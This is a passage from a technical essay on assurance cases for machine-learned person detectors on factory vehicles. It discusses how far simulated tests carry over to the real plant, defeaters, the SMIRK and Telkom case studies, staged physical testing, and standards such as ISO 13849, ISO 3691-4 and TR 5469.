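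The fourth premise is that the test platform represents the operating platform. In a simulated test, the platform includes the renderer, the virtual camera and the simulator's clock. Simulation can show which of these affect the results. If doubling the image noise changes none of the results, an error in the noise model is probably harmless, but if it changes them substantially, the team should measure the real camera's noise carefully.

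A team has to show that its simulator is accurate by calibrating it against measured points and by staging the same scenes in the simulator and on the floor, because simulated results alone cannot show this. One could object that the team will never stage the most dangerous scenes, and that its paired results apply to only one version of the detector. The team can respond by limiting its claim to scenes like those it has staged and by repeating the paired tests after a change. AMLAS requires a "sufficiently representative" platform, but the team has to decide how many scenes that pass in simulation may fail on the floor before the platform no longer qualifies.

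**Premise 5 is that the detector passed the tests.** The simulator's log supports this directly if it records the software version, the pass criterion and every run, including those that failed or crashed.

The log can still be wrong. The test program might mistakenly count a late stop as a pass, or the control system might get the workers' true positions directly from the simulator. An effective check is to run the tests with a detector that never reports anyone. If it passes, the test program is faulty.

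**Premise 6: the result still holds after integration and during use.** In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. A factory team can do the same by sending rendered images to the plant's computer. It can also deliberately delay or drop messages to see whether the transporters still stop.

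Conditions in the plant will change after the tests, and the detector's output doesn't show which people it missed, so the team needs another source of information, such as the transporters' laser scanners. If a scanner makes a transporter stop for something where the camera system detected nobody, someone should look at the recorded image. Paterson and colleagues also ask for a log of deployment assumptions. For this hall, the log might include the range of brightness in the tests, so that transporters slow down automatically when the hall becomes darker than that.

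### What a simulated pass supports

A simulated pass is direct evidence only for premise 5, that the detector met the requirement in the tested scenes on the tested platform. Applying this result to the real plant also depends on premise 3, which connects the chosen scenes to situations that occur in the hall, and premise 4, which connects each scene's simulated outcome to its outcome in reality.

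Either connection can fail without the other. Tests in a perfect simulator that contains only the day shift don't show whether the detector would recognize a night cleaner pushing a tall machine. A simulator that includes every person and object in the hall can still give misleading results if it delivers each image instantly. Running more scenes solves neither problem. A diagram in which "the detector passed" directly supports "the detector is safe in the hall" therefore contains what SCSC calls a leap of faith.

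Suppose the detector passes 3,000 representative simulated approaches without a failure, but premise 4 rests on only 100 paired scenes, none with a false pass. Under the limits worked out earlier, the failure rate on the floor could be as high as about 3.7 percent, which is 37 times what the requirement permits. The team must either collect far more evidence from the floor or claim less for the camera and rely more on the scanner.

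### A defeater and what to do about it

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. For example, a reviewer walking through the factory hall might see that one aisle has a glossy coating, while every floor in the simulator is matt, and write, "The renderer contains no reflective floor."

A ceiling camera sees the lamps reflected in the floor. If a lamp hangs at the same height as the camera and 4 metres to one side, its reflection appears on the floor halfway between them, 2 metres from the point below the camera. The bright patch may cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which makes a worker in dark overalls beside the patch harder to see.

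The defeater challenges premise 4, because simulated scenes in that aisle look different from real ones. It leaves premise 5 untouched, since the detector did pass the tests. It also does not prove that the detector fails in the aisle. The team has several ways to respond:

| Response | What the team does | What it still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refute it | Measures the floor and finds that it reflects too little to affect the image | Whether this holds when the floor is wet or newly polished |
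| Show that it is harmless | Stages scenes in the aisle with the real camera | Whether the scenes include dark clothing and every lamp |
| Repair the simulator | Adds a measured reflective material and repeats the tests | Whether the new renderer still predicts real results |
| Change the plant | Covers the floor with a matt coating | How long the coating lasts |
| Narrow the claim | Excludes the aisle and makes transporters crawl there | Whether the speed limit always works |

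Matt paint could solve the problem in a weekend and may be cheaper than repairing the simulator, which is the obvious response for a developer. Repairing the simulator changes the renderer, so the earlier paired results no longer apply without a new check.

The team may also accept the remaining doubt if it can show that the doubt is small. Without any evidence from the aisle, a cautious team would assume that the detector misses everyone there. If 1 percent of all encounters take place in the aisle, this would add up to 1 percentage point to the failure rate, ten times the permitted 0.1 percent, which is too much to accept. If only one encounter in 100,000 takes place there, it would add at most 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of the permitted rate. The team could then record the defeater as an accepted risk, along with who accepted it and a rule to reopen the question if traffic in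 the aisle increases.

### Does the structure help?

Supporters say that structured arguments expose gaps. Wei and colleagues report that companies using GSN find safety arguments easier to understand, which helps developers, assessors and authorities discuss them and agree sooner. Some of these researchers originated GSN, so they are not neutral, but the ceiling camera example gives their view some support. A test report that gave only the 3,000 passes would look convincing, but listing premise 4 separately makes it obvious that only 100 pairs support it.

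Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a paper from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, are more critical. They point out that GSN concerns the form of an argument and gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Teams sometimes draw the diagram after they have made their decisions, so it documents a conclusion that nobody seriously tested and does nothing to check confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook objections. Simulation may make this worse because a team can add another thousand passing tests overnight to make its case look more impressive.

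Chen and colleagues also criticise AMLAS for requiring much manual work and evidence that is difficult to produce, and for focusing more on development than on systems that keep learning in use. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is mainly conceptual. Researchers, including one of AMLAS's developers, have applied it in healthcare, road transport and aerospace. These applications show that teams can use the method, but not that it made their systems safer.

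Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is meant to counter confirmation bias by making defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false, a regular part of the assurance case. Developers have to look for defeaters and then refute each one or accept it openly. The aim is indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

The framework permits five kinds of reasoning step. A team can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent or more useful one, split it into parts, support it with a calculation, or connect it to evidence. A side claim justifies each step. For the ceiling camera, moving from "the detector meets the requirement in simulation" to "the detector meets it in the hall" is a replacement, and premises 3 and 4 are the side claims it needs. This is better than an unexplained arrow because the team must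 say why the simulator is a fair substitute to complete the step.

According to Chen and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 still has problems with confirmation bias, measuring confidence and handling the doubts that remain, and it has no standard way to ensure that a team has considered everything. They propose dividing development into phases and examining each under six headings from manufacturing quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. Under "environment", a team might well ask about the floor. But somebody still has to know that the floor is glossy, so a completed checklist does not mean that the list of defeaters is complete.

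Measuring confidence is harder. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) discuss the problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Safety cases for these systems often present the main claim as simply true or false when the evidence does not justify that certainty. A factory team that is 95 percent sure of each of the six premises can be 73.5 percent sure of all six if the premises are independent. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 70 to 95 percent. The premises are unlikely to be independent, because a team that misunderstands the hall may get both the scenes and the renderer wrong. The 95 percent for each premise is also usually a matter of judgement.

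In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why arguments about AI-based systems remain uncertain and suggest extensions to conventional methods. They say only that a combination of these extensions may narrow the gap in integrity between AI-based systems and conventional safety-critical ones. A similarly modest claim seems right for a factory detector, since the structure of an assurance argument helps people find missing evidence but cannot replace it.

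The benefit probably depends on who looks for the defeaters, and when. Developers have little reason to search hard once the tests have succeeded, so it makes sense to ask outsiders to look before the tests begin. Two reviewers working separately can also help estimate roughly how many defeaters remain undiscovered. If one finds 12, the other finds 10 and 6 appear on both lists, a method biologists use to count animals suggests a total of about 12 × 10/6, or 20. The reviewers have found 16 between them, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes all defeaters are equally easy to find, and both reviewers are likely to miss some, such as a problem that occurs only on winter nights.

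## Assurance cases built on simulated tests

Outsiders can look for defeaters only if they can see both the argument and its evidence, and few teams publish both. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) aimed to fill this gap with a complete case, along with the software and the images. The system brakes for pedestrians on a simulated country road. Two other cases are set in factories. One, from Telkom University in Indonesia, uses a model car in a mock-up, and the other is a 2021 proposal that uses an automated guided vehicle as its example. Readers can assess each case by comparing what the team claimed with what it simulated and measured.

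### A model car at Telkom University

*Safety Assurance Case for Autonomous Vehicle Object Detection*, a conference paper by Syafira, Selviandro and Wulandari (2024), argues that vehicles in smart factories need standardised safety documents. It uses SACM to structure the safety claims for a vehicle with the object detector YOLOv8. *The Adoption of SACM to Support the Safety Assurance of AV Object Recognition System*, Syafira's master's thesis (2025), follows all six AMLAS stages using SACM and adds tests with a Donkey Car S1.

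The model car represents a transporter that has to detect packages, drive towards them and steer around them in narrow aisles. The factory is a physical mock-up, so the images contain real light and lens effects. Syafira collected 1,775 images with varied lighting, partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds, and used 1,255 for training, 354 for validation and 166 for the final test.

Even a perfect score on the 166 test images would be weak evidence of a low miss rate. If each image counts as one independent trial, no misses in 166 trials give a 95 percent upper bound of about 1.8 percent on the miss rate. A transporter that meets ten obstacles an hour could still miss one every five to six hours. If the images show only 20 different arrangements of packages, photographed several times each, and each arrangement counts as one trial, the bound rises to about 14 percent.

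Adding the 354 validation images would lower the overall bound to 0.6 percent, but developers normally use such images to choose between versions of a detector, so they are not an independent test. All these bounds apply only to new images from the same mock-up, and the miss rate for full-size pallets or for workers could be much higher.

Syafira left out augmentation (adding altered copies of images, such as darker or mirrored ones), arguing that omitting it keeps the scores realistic. That reasoning is doubtful, because developers can augment the training images and leave the test images untouched. Omitting augmentation reduces the variety in the training images without making the test more realistic.

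The project also upgraded its camera, from a Pi camera (a small module for the Raspberry Pi computer) in the first attempt to a smartphone in the second. Results from the first camera are weak evidence about the second, and a real transporter would probably have yet another.

The car also has an ultrasonic sensor, which can override the detector to prevent a collision. This makes the car safer but the test harder to interpret. Suppose the car approaches an obstacle 100 times, the detector misses it ten times, and the ultrasonic sensor stops the car in nine of those cases. The car avoids a collision in 99 percent of approaches even though the detector's recall is 90 percent. To measure the detector, the tester has to switch off the override or record which component stopped the car.

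A person also supervises the car. Syafira classes it as Level 2 on a scale developed for road vehicles, meaning that it automates some functions but still needs human oversight or a predefined path. A plant could rely on this argument for a driverless transporter only if it paid someone to watch each vehicle closely enough to intervene.

The thesis covers obstacle detection and crash avoidance but not path planning or motion control, and it states that the work does not extend to real-world deployment or field testing. The abstract makes a stronger claim, offering a "replicable methodology for ensuring the safe deployment" of learned components. The project shows that an AMLAS argument for a small factory vehicle can be written in SACM, and other teams could reuse the argument's structure. But a repeatable method does not necessarily ensure safety, and tests in a mock-up cannot establish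 that this one does.

Syafira also concludes that SACM makes safety arguments more transparent and easier to maintain, partly because it can represent counterclaims. But the thesis compares SACM with version 2 of GSN, and version 3 had already added counterclaims in 2021. The library catalogue also lists Selviandro alongside Syafira, and Selviandro was the first author of a 2020 paper on a visual notation for SACM, so the comparison is not entirely independent. A fairer test would plant errors in an argument, show it to one group of reviewers in SACM and to another in the current GSN, and count the errors each group finds.

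### SMIRK, a car that exists only in a simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system from an earlier project in the SMILE series, which later led to the SIMLAN factory simulator. It runs in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

A simulated radar first looks for objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly check compares the image with the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and always at full power.

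The anomaly check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs familiar images well, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. The developers added this check because unnecessary braking can also kill. They judged missing a pedestrian to be the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake if the system misses one and cannot counteract sudden, unnecessary braking.

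Borg and colleagues kept the operating domain as small as possible. SMIRK drives at up to 70 kilometres an hour on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, always upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. People sitting or lying on the road are outside the domain.

Eight human figures came from the simulator's catalogue, and each appeared in 616 scripted scenes. Five plain shapes (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) each crossed the road in another 20 scenes. The team gave each dataset its own figures. They trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, a man in business clothes and the cylinder. The final verification set contained a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. Engineers from Infotiv, who had taken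 no part in developing the detector, led the verification.

This separation avoids the near-identical training and test images that made Khan and colleagues' simulated scores suspect. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people. Even if these three were a random sample of real pedestrians and the detector recognised all of them, it could still fail to recognise up to 63 percent of pedestrians, at 95 percent confidence. The small sample matters less if the system will be used only in the simulator, which has eight human figures.

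The table shows four of the requirements and the verification results. A false positive is a box that does not match a pedestrian closely enough.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
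| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates recall because the researchers divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. When a pedestrian was present, the detector found them 99.9 percent of the time on its own and 98.0 percent of the time with the anomaly check.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row casts doubt on this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 percent of sequences, while the paper's results table allows 3 percent. The complete system had that many misses in 2.3 percent of sequences, so it meets only the 3 percent limit. One of the limits may be a typing error, but an assessor would have to find out which limit is correct before accepting the claim.

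Within 80 metres, the anomaly check removed 307 false positives but also discarded 2,762 correct detections, which raised the number of misses from 210 to 2,972. The overall results do not show that 2,546 of the discarded detections were of the construction worker. Recall for him fell from 99.9 to 96.2 percent, while recall for the businesswoman barely changed. The most likely reason is his clothing, since the human figures in the training images wore casual or business clothes.

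This result matters for any similar check in a factory, where most people wear work clothes. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. If it wrongly rejects a worker in one image, it will not brake for him even if every later image is clear.

### Two collisions and a successful test

To test the complete system, the team used pairwise sampling to reduce 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenes with a pedestrian, and 324 combinations to 13 scenes with a plain shape. It then repeated all 38 scenes, randomly changing the numerical settings by up to 10 percent. SMIRK braked in every scene with a pedestrian and never braked for a shape.

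In two of the 25 original pedestrian scenes, the car still hit the pedestrian. Both scenes count as passes because the criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake. In one, a pedestrian 15 metres away walked towards a car travelling at 11 metres a second, and braking cut the car's speed to 3.1 metres a second before the collision. This outcome fits the safety requirement, which accepts a lower impact speed when a collision is unavoidable.

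The other collision is harder to explain. A pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres a second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. If it had started braking at 20 metres and slowed by 7 metres per second squared (an assumed but ordinary figure for hard braking), it would have hit the pedestrian at about 6 metres a second. The braking must therefore have taken effect very late. The reported delay is nevertheless zero, because the researchers measured only the time from the radar's first warning to the brake command, which excludes any delay from a late radar warning or slow brakes.

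The system tests could also easily have missed the problem with the construction worker. He appeared in four of the 25 scenes, or eight runs including repeats. If the anomaly check wrongly rejected him in 4 percent of encounters, there would still be a 72 percent chance that all eight runs would succeed.

The evidence for SMIRK within the simulator is strong in most respects. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data plan. The team compared the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how much work remained, a method similar to the two-reviewer estimate of undiscovered defeaters. The case includes all 34 documents that AMLAS requires, and outsiders can trace changes to the software and its requirements.

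The argument for SMIRK is easier to complete than one for a factory because SMIRK operates in the simulator where the team tested it. The hardest premise in the ceiling camera example, that the test platform represents the operating one, is true almost by definition for SMIRK. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of the case on data and deployment would change most for a real vehicle. Even another simulator might give different results, as the earlier comparison of PreScan and Pro-SiVIC showed.

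The industrial partners were concerned about liability and did not want their names on anything that might imply responsibility, so the team removed most traces of who had contributed what and added disclaimers. The researchers accept that this weakens their work. A plant operator would need a record of who contributed what, because somebody has to answer for each claim before a machine runs among people.

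### What SMIRK taught its developers

The most important lesson is that simulated training data needs deliberately added negative examples, which are things in an image that are not people. A detector trained on real images learns to ignore posts, bins and tree trunks because those images are full of them. In a simulator, nothing appears unless a script puts it there, and apart from drifting clouds, SMIRK's scenes had almost no variation beyond the scripted movements. The team added images of the cylinder, which made up 0.23 percent of the development data, and found that the detector needed them to tell pedestrians from simple shapes. It still mistook cones and spheres for people in the developers' tests, and pyramids in the final verification.

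The rate of false positives per image is also misleadingly low, because about 96 percent of the verification images within 80 metres contain a pedestrian and so offer little opportunity to mistake something else for one. Roughly half of the detector's 330 false positives in this range were pyramids. Dividing the number of pyramids by the roughly 5,880 images without a pedestrian gives a rate of almost 3 percent, compared with 0.21 percent for all false positives over all images. The anomaly check rejected every pyramid, but these tests cannot show whether it would reject an object such as a jacket hanging from a trolley.

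Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify negative examples for simulated data. A factory team can collect real ones by photographing the plant when nobody is in the aisles. Taking these pictures endangers no one, and they contain objects that a modeller might forget. They also need less labelling, since a person only has to confirm that nobody is in them. They would help reduce false alarms but would not make simulated people more realistic.

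The standard scores for object detection confuse people who are new to the field. In one SMIRK image, the detector's box was much smaller than the true box, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm had greatly enlarged the true box. The overlap between the two boxes (IoU) was only 0.3, so the result counted as a false positive, although braking would have been correct. The team therefore used "false positive" only for the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for unnecessary braking by the car. Without this distinction, an engineer could mistake 330 false positives for 330 unnecessary stops.

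The developers also had to agree on what makes one version of a detector better than another. YOLOv5 normally chooses a version by a weighted score, with 10 percent of the weight on average precision at an IoU of 0.5 and 90 percent on the mean over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The SMIRK team used only the first of these because it is easier to explain in a safety argument. The choice can change which version wins, as in this invented example:

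| | Average precision at 0.5 | Mean over 0.5 to 0.95 | Default score | SMIRK's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.99 |
| Version B | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.771 | 0.96 |

Version B draws tighter boxes, which would help a forklift find the opening in a pallet. Version A has the better average precision under the looser rule, which is probably more useful when the forklift has to stop for people. The training software chooses between versions using a default formula unless somebody changes it, so an assurance case should state and justify the formula.

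Two technical limits would also matter in a factory. The anomaly check was unreliable at short range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. A transporter that needs to detect workers at about 5 metres would therefore lack the check when it was most needed. The simplified radar used one signature for all pedestrians and another for all the plain shapes. Borg and colleagues say that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system test results.

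The successor project, SMILE IV, extends this work to factory robots. In a thesis from Toronto, Sivakumar (2024) surveyed research on safety cases and found critical areas that lack complete ones. Sivakumar also built a safety case by hand for a learned component of an autonomous vehicle, then experimented with generating safety cases automatically using GPT-4, a language model. Automatic drafting could save a team some paperwork, but the team would still have to collect the evidence.

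### A guided vehicle that reads hand signals

The 2021 proposal concerns a mobile robot that shares a route with people on foot. A human forklift driver watches where people look and whether they wave the forklift through. The robot would instead use a learned component to recognise when someone has seen it and is giving way. The dangerous error is to detect such a signal when the person has not given one, because the robot would then drive on.

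The proposal splits the assurance case into two claims. The first is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning the team has taken every safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost. The second is that the error rate meets a fixed target, such as at most one false signal in N cases. The team could derive N by comparing the robot with a human driver. Both claims are necessary because the best available technology may still be too dangerous. The proposal gives the example of a leading traffic-sign recogniser that might get one stop sign in 200 wrong.

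Improving the training and analysing errors help to show that the team has reduced the risk as far as is practicable, but only a test on fresh, representative data can show that the detector meets the target. Teams often use the same simulator for both purposes. Once developers have used a simulated scene to improve the detector, that scene can support only the claim that they have reduced the risk.

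The proposal uses the example of a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly confirming that the robot meets its target. If N were 1,000, this would take about 9,200 independent tests without an error, compared with about 3,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence. But the proposal gives no value for N and reports no tests, simulated or real, so it provides a structure for the argument but no evidence that any robot satisfies it.

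### The three cases compared

| | Telkom model car | SMIRK | Guided vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A small physical mock-up of a factory | A car, its sensors, a road and pedestrians | Nothing |
| Measured | Object detection on the mock-up | Detection, braking, position error and processing time | Nothing |
| Size of the final detection test | 166 images | 208,884 images of three people and two shapes | None |
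| Main claim | SACM and AMLAS can support safe deployment | The learned component is safe enough for its small simulated domain | Two separate risk criteria make a clearer argument |
| Support for the claim | Good for writing the argument, weak for safe deployment | Good in the simulator, apart from one disputed requirement | Plausible reasoning, but no trial |

None of the three cases tests a detector of people in a working factory. They also don't stage the same scenes in simulation and in reality, so they don't estimate how often a test passed in simulation would fail in reality. SMIRK comes closest to a complete argument but has no real counterpart to its simulation. The Telkom car has real images and could provide such a comparison with little work. A student could build a rendered copy of the mock-up, arrange the packages in the same 200 random ways in both, and count how often the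 results differ. The result would apply only to packages in a model factory, but it would show other teams how to make the comparison.

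## Physical tests, standards and legal approval

None of these three teams had to deploy a machine among people. A manufacturer that wants to do so must still run physical tests after the detector passes in simulation, and comply with machine-safety standards and the law. It makes sense to start with the tests that endanger nobody.

| Stage | Question that simulation left open | What triggers a repeat |
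|---|---|---|
| Real computer and camera, simulated scenes | Does the final hardware give the same results, and quickly enough? | New computer or camera, retrained model |
| Staged tests with dummies | Does the real machine find a solid figure and stop in time? | New brakes, load, speed or camera, retrained model |
| Acceptance test on site | Does the installed system cover this hall? | New layout, moved camera, new lamps |
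| Shadow mode | How often is the detector wrong during ordinary work? | New camera, retrained model, new kind of work |
| Limited operation | How do people behave once the machine responds to them? | Higher speed, new area, more vehicles |
| Monitoring | Has the plant changed since the tests? | Continuous; an alarm sends the team back to an earlier stage |

### From the test bench to the hall

In bench tests, engineers send rendered images to the computer that will run in the plant, as the deployment stage of AMLAS calls for. They should record the slowest response as well as the average. If the computer takes 58 milliseconds for most images but half a second for one in 1,000, the slow images add less than half a millisecond to the average. But at ten images a second, a slow one occurs every 100 seconds, and a transporter moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 75 centimetres before the result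 arrives. Computers can also slow down as they heat up, so the test should last a whole shift.

Images sent straight to the computer bypass the camera's lens and sensor. Engineers can include both in the test by pointing the camera at a screen, but a screen is far dimmer than sunlight through a loading bay door. They therefore need a bright lamp and a real object to test the exposure control.

Staged tests also account for the machine's weight and the floor's grip. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires self-propelled machines to brake safely under every load, speed, ground condition and gradient that the manufacturer allows. The transporter in the earlier examples brakes at 1 metre per second squared and needs 1.125 metres to stop. On a ramp that drops 3 centimetres per metre, gravity reduces that deceleration by about 0.29 metres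 per second squared, so the transporter needs 1.59 metres to stop, 47 centimetres more than a simulator with a flat floor would show.

The dummy also needs checking, because the detector has to respond to it as it would to a person. The team can photograph a volunteer and the dummy in the same safe positions and compare how often the detector finds each. If it finds the volunteer in 98 of 100 images and the dummy in 70, the staged tests will underestimate how reliably it detects people. The opposite result is worse, because the machine would then stop more reliably for the dummy than for a worker.

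The acceptance test takes place in the finished installation. While the vehicles are parked, a tester might walk a grid with points 2 metres apart, standing and then crouching at each one. An area of 300 square metres, the size of the Tuve scan, has about 75 points. At a minute per check, the 150 checks would take two and a half hours. The checks would reveal floor hidden behind a rack, which the Leuven planning program counts as covered. After somebody moves a rack, the tester can repeat only the checks near it.

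### Shadow mode and the first weeks of work

In shadow mode, the detector runs in the working plant and its output is recorded but controls nothing. As in the ceiling camera example, if a scanner stops the vehicle and there is no matching detection, the detector may have missed a person. But a scanner covers only a few metres around the vehicle, so somebody also has to label a random sample of camera images.

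Shadow mode collects encounters much faster than staging does. Ten transporters that each meet ten people an hour for 16 hours a day produce 1,600 encounters a day, so collecting 3,000 takes less than two days. However, these encounters involve the same few dozen workers. Even at this rate, the fleet would need 51 years to collect the 30 million failure-free encounters needed to demonstrate the usual failure rate for a safety function.

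False alarms are easier to count. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a road-vehicle requirement that allows a false stop sign in up to 1 percent of frames. At ten frames a second, that could mean one every ten seconds. If a factory robot with the same error rate stops only after three detections in a row, and its errors are independent, it makes an unnecessary stop about every 28 hours. But a jacket on a trolley can look like a person in every frame, and the robot would then stop each time the trolley passed. Shadow mode shows how often this would happen in an ordinary week.

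It cannot show how workers will respond, because the detector does not yet influence the machine. Limited operation answers that question with a few slow vehicles in one area and a supervisor nearby. The evidence applies only at the speed of the test. With the ceiling camera, a transporter at 1.5 metres a second had to detect an approaching worker 5.385 metres away. At half that speed:

```
    transporter:  0.75 × 0.6 + 0.75² / (2 × 1)   = 0.731 m
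    worker:       1.6 × (0.6 + 0.75)             = 2.160 m
    total                                        = 2.891 m
```

A detector that finds people only within 3 metres would work well for months at the lower speed and fail as soon as the plant raised the speed. Before raising it, the team should check the recordings to confirm that the detector has already found people at the longer distance the higher speed requires.

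Monitoring continues for as long as the machine runs. A plant can simply count the scanner stops that the detector did not anticipate. If it normally has 20 a week, chance alone would produce 35 or more in fewer than one week in 500, so the plant should investigate any such week. Software can also check the images before they reach the detector. In Hawkins's example, it can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels, and put the vehicle into a safe state.

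Adler and Feth, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor maker SICK, propose going further by giving each machine an assurance case that other machines can read. If a camera's results are valid only within a certain temperature range, a transporter that receives them could check the temperature before using them. Like the brightness limit for the ceiling camera, this check works only for conditions that somebody has listed and a sensor can measure.

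A retrained model should go back through every stage that involves the detector. It can run in shadow mode while the old model still controls the machine. People then need to review the images on which the two models disagree, plus a random sample, because a worker whom both models miss causes no disagreement.

### What the machine-safety standards ask

ISO 13849 is the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. Its first part, revised in 2023, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level d, common for functions that stop a machine to protect a person, corresponds to one dangerous failure every 1 to 10 million hours. To reach it, designers consider how long components last, whether a second channel takes over when the first fails, how many of its own faults the system detects, and whether one cause could disable both channels. They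 then validate the result by analysis, and by testing where analysis is not enough.

This calculation covers only equipment breakdowns, so a detector can run on hardware that meets level d and still miss one person in 100. ISO 13849 also covers mistakes in design and software, but its methods require someone to specify what the software should do and check the program against that specification. Nobody can write that specification for a detector, because it would have to define which sets of pixels show a person.

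IEC 61496 is the standard for protective sensors. Its third part covers laser scanners, which measure the distance to whatever reflects their light. According to Adler and Feth, such standards set very precise requirements for one sensor technology with a fixed method of evaluating data. A laboratory can test a scanner with test pieces of a set size and very low reflectance, because size, distance and reflectance largely determine whether the scanner responds. No comparable set of measurements predicts whether a learned detector will recognise a worker.

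IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, covers subjects that the older standards leave out, including new sensors, combinations of sensors, outdoor use and the classification of objects. It requires developers to analyse what the sensor can do in the intended application, so it suits a camera with a detector better than the older standards do. Adler and Feth argue that the industry had come to equate safety with conformance to sensor standards, and that this limited better designs. SICK sells sensors and supports the specification, so it has an interest in the argument, but the older standards do omit these subjects.

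The current standard for driverless trucks is ISO 3691-4, revised in 2023. It requires performance level d for detecting people and specifies test bodies. One is a cylinder 200 millimetres across and 600 long, lying on the floor, and another is 70 millimetres across and 400 high, standing upright like a lower leg. A scanner can detect both, but a perfect detector of people should ignore them, and SMIRK's developers trained their detector to ignore a cylinder. A truck that relied on recognition alone could therefore fail the standard test by correctly ignoring the test bodies.

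ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in its first part and complete robot cells in its second. The new edition absorbed earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, including a formula for the distance at which a robot must begin to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.3 seconds, and the arm stops in another 0.4 seconds over 20 centimetres:

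```
    person's movement:            1.6 × (0.3 + 0.4)   = 1.12 m
    robot before braking:         1.0 × 0.3           = 0.30 m
    robot while braking:                                0.20 m
    allowance for an arm's reach:                       0.85 m
    error in person's position:                         0.10 m
    error in robot's position:                          0.02 m
    total                                             = 2.59 m
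```

A slow detector increases the reaction time in the formula, and an inaccurate one increases the error in the person's position. The formula has no term for a person the system never detects, because it assumes that the sensor reliably reports anyone within range.

None of these standards appears to set conditions under which simulated images can replace physical tests of a person detector. Simulation can still support the analysis, for example by showing where a scanner's field has gaps.

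### Guidance on learned components

The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals directly with learned components. It distinguishes between AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It also classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. A deep network for detecting people would probably fall in the middle of its three classes, where existing standards are not enough but developers can make up the difference with additional methods.

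TR 5469 discusses virtual testing alongside physical testing, but it is not mandatory. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a guide from the certification company Nemko Digital, describes the report as informative guidance and a foundation for the TS 22440 series. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, says the first part of that series will contain requirements to be used with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the series gives specific details on machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety.

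The series was still in preparation in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Developers can use the drafts to prepare, but the drafts will probably change.

### Letting a certified scanner do the stopping

Because learned detectors are hard to certify, many designers leave the safety function to a certified laser scanner. The scanner monitors a protective field around the transporter and cuts the drive if anything enters it. The detector detects objects further ahead and signals the transporter to slow down or take another route. It cannot switch off the scanner or shrink the protective field.

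Suppose a transporter meets ten people an hour and, without a detector, the scanner stops it abruptly each time. A detector that recognises 95 percent of them early enough reduces this to one abrupt stop every two hours. The other 5 percent of encounters delay the transporter, but the scanner still protects the person. The safety argument then rests mainly on the scanner, so the team no longer has to demonstrate a miss rate of one in ten million for the detector. Fraunhofer's protective checks around a learned motion planner follow the same principle.

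The advantage disappears if the detector can relax the protection. Suppose the transporter normally moves at 0.75 metres a second and speeds up to 1.5 when the ceiling camera reports an empty aisle. Its braking distance then rises from 0.28 metres to 1.125. The scanner still protects workers if its field always grows with the speed. If the field stays at the shorter length, the transporter can hit a worker the detector missed before it stops, so the detector has become part of the safety function. Fraunhofer's forklifts at blind corners are a harder case, because a scanner on the forklift cannot detect a worker around the corner.

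A laser scanner usually scans a single flat plane near the floor, so it can detect a worker's legs but miss a hand below that plane or a torso leaning out from a shelf. The Michigan team added cameras to its robot partly because laser scanners miss such things close to the vehicle. The assurance case has to list these situations and assign each one to another measure, such as a bumper, a speed limit or a barrier. Relying on the detector for any of them would again require proof that the detector works.

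### European law from 2027

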